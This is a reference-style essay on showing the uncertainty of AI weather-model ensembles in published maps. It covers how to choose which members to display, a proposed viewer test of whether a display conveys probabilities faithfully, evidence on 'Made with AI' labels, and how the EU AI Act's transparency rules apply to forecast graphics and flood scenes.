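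FitzRoy's forecast of the flood in south-eastern Missouri in July 2026 is the best counterevidence. More than 200 mm of rain fell in less than 12 hours, about two years after the model's training data ended. FitzRoy predicted a narrow band of similar intensity, with some error in its position, while the operational models showed too little rain, put it in the wrong place, or both. But the flood may still have resembled events in the training data. The archive goes back to 1990 and includes Hurricane Harvey, which brought far more rain to Texas in 2017. The researchers also chose their case studies because heavy rain had fallen, so the cases can't show how often FitzRoy predicts such floods that don't happen.

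Stretching the spread by a factor estimated from past errors doesn't help with an event that has never happened, because it has no past errors. FGN's four networks may disagree more in unfamiliar weather, which would widen the spread when that is needed. But all four learned from the same archive, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

McGibbon and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in their own model. They reran the years since 1940 with the observed ocean warming but kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level, a combination that never occurred. The model produced only about half of the observed global warming from 1980 to 2019. They consider this shortfall too large to be physical, since warmer oceans should also warm the land, and conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting warming. All of their runs with fixed carbon dioxide came from a model with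 this shortcut, so close agreement among them would not have been evidence that they were right.

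## What would make a published picture show its uncertainty?

A well-calibrated ensemble does the public little good if a website publishes only one of its maps. Publishers decide how many members to show, what to write beside them and which software draws the picture, with little direct evidence to guide them.

### From an ensemble to one picture

Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues advise publishers to show one member of an ensemble if the members are similar, and otherwise to mark the uncertain regions or show several members. They also recommend teaching users that a detailed image does not indicate a confident forecast. They didn't test this advice on viewers, and they call for research into what works for different users.

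The advice does not define a small spread. Suppose a town issues a warning when rain exceeds 8 mm/h, and the ensemble members range from 7 to 9 mm/h. The spread is small, but only some members exceed the warning level. So the publisher has to check the chance of crossing the threshold that matters as well as the spread. Agreement among a few members is also weak evidence of certainty. An event with a 74% chance will appear in all ten members of a perfect ensemble about one time in 20. With 50 members, the same is true of an event with a 94% chance.

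Marking doubtful regions can mislead readers if the publisher marks the wrong quantity. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* includes a chart of a low-pressure system, colored orange where the ensemble members' pressure values differ most and blue where they differ least. The area near the center of the low is blue, but the wind direction there was very uncertain because it depended on where each member put the center. Someone planning for wind could easily mistake the blue area for the most reliable part of the forecast. ECMWF calls probabilities the most consistent way to convey forecast uncertainty.

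Two maps, one for each path and each captioned "5 of 10 forecasts", would show that the rain band will hit either A or B but not both. Shading both places as doubtful wouldn't show this. Two maps also take up less room than ten. This works because the forecasts fall into two clear groups. If they were scattered evenly along a coast, any grouping would be somewhat arbitrary.

A publisher may also want to show one particular ensemble member. *Classification of Use Cases for Ensemble Weather Forecasts* lists the most likely outcome and the highest-impact one as possible choices, depending on the decision being made. The highest-impact map is useful to an emergency planner, but the caption has to explain how the publisher chose it, or readers will mistake the worst case for the forecast.

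### Maps plotted from data

Forecast maps and charts should come from software that plots the forecast's values, never from an image generator. The Idaho wind map showed invented towns, and even the best image generator in the infographic test made a mistake in about half of its graphics. Anyone with the data can check a plotted map by redrawing it, but they would have to check a generated map name by name.

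The rule allows generative weather models, because their output is a grid of numbers that ordinary software can color. A language model could also write the plotting code, if someone checks it. Flood scenes need a looser rule, because plotting software can't turn data into a realistic photograph. The water's edge should come from a flood model and measured ground heights, and the image generator should supply only the look of the water.

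Plotting makes the names and numbers right. It does nothing for uncertainty, because one perfectly plotted member still hides the other nine.

### A test of faithful display

A display is faithful if viewers infer from it roughly the probabilities that a calibrated forecast supports. The test below is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented.

1. Choose an event that people could check afterwards, such as more than 8 mm/h of rain at A on Thursday afternoon.
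2. Take the chance of that event from an ensemble whose probabilities have proved reliable for similar events.
3. Show the display to people from its intended audience, and ask each of them for the chance of the event.
4. Compare each answer with the forecast's probability.
5. Repeat with forecasts of different probabilities.

Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance of heavy rain at A. People who see one member, with the rain band over A, estimate 85% on average, while people who see all ten members estimate 55%. The first estimate is 35 points too high and the second is 5 points too high, so the ten maps convey the forecast much more faithfully. Someone who moves a car out of a low-lying garage whenever the chance of heavy rain exceeds 60% would move it after seeing one map and leave it after seeing ten.

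But the average answer can hide serious errors. The table adds two more cases, and its last column gives the average distance between a viewer's answer and 50%.

| Display | Viewers' answers | Average answer | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, with rain over A | All 85% | 85% | 35 points |
| One member, chosen at random for each viewer | Half 85%, half 15% | 50% | 35 points |
| Ten members, viewers agree | All 55% | 55% | 5 points |
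| Ten members, viewers disagree | Half 20%, half 90% | 55% | 35 points |

In the second row, half the viewers see a map with rain over A and half see one with rain over B. Their average answer is correct, but each viewer is badly misled. In the last row, showing ten maps works no better than showing one, perhaps because some viewers focused on the maps with rain over A and others on the maps without it. Testers should therefore measure the average error of individual answers as well as the average answer.

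They should also look at groups of viewers separately, since people who see their own home under a storm on one of the maps may answer differently from their neighbors.

Step 5 guards against another false pass. People who answer 55% to everything would look well informed when the forecast is 50%, but not when it is 10% or 90%.

A printed percentage creates a different problem, because viewers can repeat "50%" without understanding it. Many Europeans who saw "a 30% chance of rain" thought it would rain for 30% of the day. To check understanding of the rain band, testers could also ask whether B will get heavy rain if A does. The answer is no, which viewers can't work out from the two percentages.

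If answers typically vary by 25 points from person to person, the test would need about 100 viewers to estimate the average to within 5 points. Comparing three displays at three probabilities would take about 900 people who each answer once, or fewer if each person judges several forecasts. A national weather service planning a new standard map could run this test, but a newsroom with an hour to publish could not and would have to use a design that someone else has tested.

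Even a display that passes a survey test may not lead to good decisions, because respondents have time to study the picture and nothing at stake.

### What a fuller display costs

Mylne (2026), in *Probability forecasts*, notes that ensembles hold more information than single forecasts but are harder to interpret and communicate. Part of the difficulty is the extra time that both readers and professional forecasters need.

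*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for a South Korean neural network that predicts no rain, light rain or heavy rain at each point on a map, up to six hours ahead. The network also gives a confidence for each prediction. For six-hour forecasts, that confidence differed from the network's actual accuracy by 32 percentage points on average. The researchers corrected the confidence values at each point, which cut the six-hour gap to 0.3 points, but a gap of about 17 points remained for four-hour forecasts.

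This kind of correction changes the network's confidence without changing which class it chooses, so the rain map looks the same before and after. A forecaster who saw only the map could not have known that the original confidence was so far off. In the new interface, forecasters can switch between the rain map and a confidence map.

Four forecasters tried the system. The confidence map made them trust the predictions somewhat more, but they thought they were unlikely to use it in practice. The researchers attribute this to the effort of understanding it, since forecasters often have to decide quickly. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and a confidence map built into the forecasters' existing software might have done better. But the result suggests that when a display keeps uncertainty behind a button, users in a hurry will see only the sharp map.

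Simple displays leave things out, while ten maps are hard to read on a phone. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) concluded that each way of communicating uncertainty has strengths and weaknesses, so a forecasting service may need a short version for everyone and a fuller one for people who have to plan.

### AI labels and evidence

A "Made with AI" label describes where a picture came from, but not how likely the pictured outcome is. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a label with a display of evidence. The 81 participants each read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained polished inventions such as a fictional Chinese dynasty. One summary appeared with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims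 had been verified, such as "5/5". Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| Display | Invented text | Accurate text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a label, participants couldn't tell accurate text from invented text. The evidence panel helped them far more than the AI label did.

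Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI labels make people discount accurate text along with false text, but their own ratings don't clearly support this, because accurate text scored higher with the label than without one. The comparison is also weak, since only one of the three groups read accurate text without a label, and that text was always about quantum computing. The evidence for a discount comes mainly from earlier work they cite, in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate even when the headlines were true or written by people. Other studies they cite found that labels reduced belief in misleading AI-generated image posts, and that labels on health content had no significant overall effect.

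The panel's success also depended on perfect information, because the researchers set it by hand so that it always showed strong evidence for accurate text and none for invented text. They separately tested an automatic version on 200 AI-written answers, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. In separating false answers from correct ones, the amount of evidence found online scored 0.47 and the complete measure scored 0.54. The automatic panel would therefore have misled many readers. An ensemble count has the same weakness, because an overconfident ensemble would put "10 of 10" beside a storm that had only a 60% chance.

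The experiment tested text, so it provides no direct evidence about maps or flood scenes. Its claims were also either true or false, while a forecast for Thursday is neither on Monday. The nearest equivalent of "5/5 claims verified" would be a count of ensemble members. For the rain band, a caption could read: "One of 10 equally likely forecasts for Thursday, 3 to 6 p.m. Five of the 10 bring heavy rain to A. Made with an AI weather model on Monday." The last sentence is the AI label, and the first two add the uncertainty it leaves out.

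Some labels already show part of a picture's uncertainty. Climate Central's flood scenes must name the scenario they show, though they don't have to give its probability, and biologists can color an AlphaFold structure by the model's confidence in each part.

Publishers could also use words with fixed meanings. A short guide from the World Meteorological Organization uses "equally likely as not" for 45% to 54%, "more likely than not" for 55% to 69%, and "likely" for 70% to 89%. On this scale, the forecast for A is "equally likely as not", but people who saw the single map wrongly believed that heavy rain was "likely". The words help viewers only if the numbers appear beside them. The guide also illustrates a probability built into a weather icon and a "fan chart" that widens as the forecast goes further ahead.

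### Rules in force and proposals

The main legal rules on AI-generated pictures are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these rules but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively.

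Companies that provide image generators must ensure that software can recognize the output as AI-generated. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. People and organizations that use AI professionally must also put a visible label on any "deep fake", which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

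An AI-generated flood scene could be a deep fake because it shows a real street. According to the European Commission, photorealism makes this more likely, but the classification depends on whether the audience could take the picture for real in the place where it appears. The Commission does not count, for example, a television presenter walking through mountains in front of an AI-made animation of how glaciers have retreated. By the same reasoning, a scene of a future flood might not need the label when a presenter is explaining it, but probably would if it were posted alone on a news feed. The definition is harder to apply to a forecast map that looks like radar.

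The rules for text are looser. The European Commission gives the example of a meteorological institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media. The institute has to disclose the use of AI unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception doesn't apply to deep fakes, so a flood picture that counts as a deep fake needs a label even if an expert has checked it.

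Private individuals who post a deep fake on social media for purely personal reasons don't have to label it, although the generator's provider must still mark the file. The Act also excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. These two exclusions cover many pictures that could mislead people, such as fake flood photographs and sample maps in research papers.

None of the duties in Article 50 concern probability. A website could publish the single sharp map with a clear AI label and comply fully, yet viewers could still mistake a 50% chance for an 85% chance. The table separates legal requirements from guidance and proposals.

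| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Covers how likely the outcome is? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | EU law | No |
| Visible labels on deep fakes and some texts | EU law | No |
| EU code of practice on marking and labeling | Voluntary | No |
| WMO guidance on forecast uncertainty | Guidance | Yes |
| Climate Central's rules for flood scenes | Condition of use | No, only the scenario |
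| Plotting forecast graphics from data | Proposal | No |
| Test of faithful display | Proposal | Yes |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a code that sets out practical ways to comply with the Act.

National weather services could adopt both proposals for their own graphics without waiting for a new law. The WMO could then recommend them more widely. Its website says it helps members assess new systems and establish standards, and in October 2025 its members adopted a call for public, private and academic groups to work together on AI forecasting. The call, published that November (WMO, 2025), is an invitation, not a regulation. It stresses the role of national weather services as the single official voice. The services' display standards wouldn't bind private apps or people who repost a map without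 its caption.

Scientific journals could fill part of the gap that the research exclusion leaves. An editor could require authors who print a single generated map to state how they chose it, how many members the ensemble had, and how the ensemble's spread compared with its errors. Authors usually have this information already, so reporting it would take little work.

A law could go further and require a probability on every published forecast picture, but publishers might then print uncalibrated percentages, which don't seem to improve decisions. A weather service can check its past percentages against its own records, but to check calibration, a regulator would need every app and website to keep its old forecasts and hand them over.
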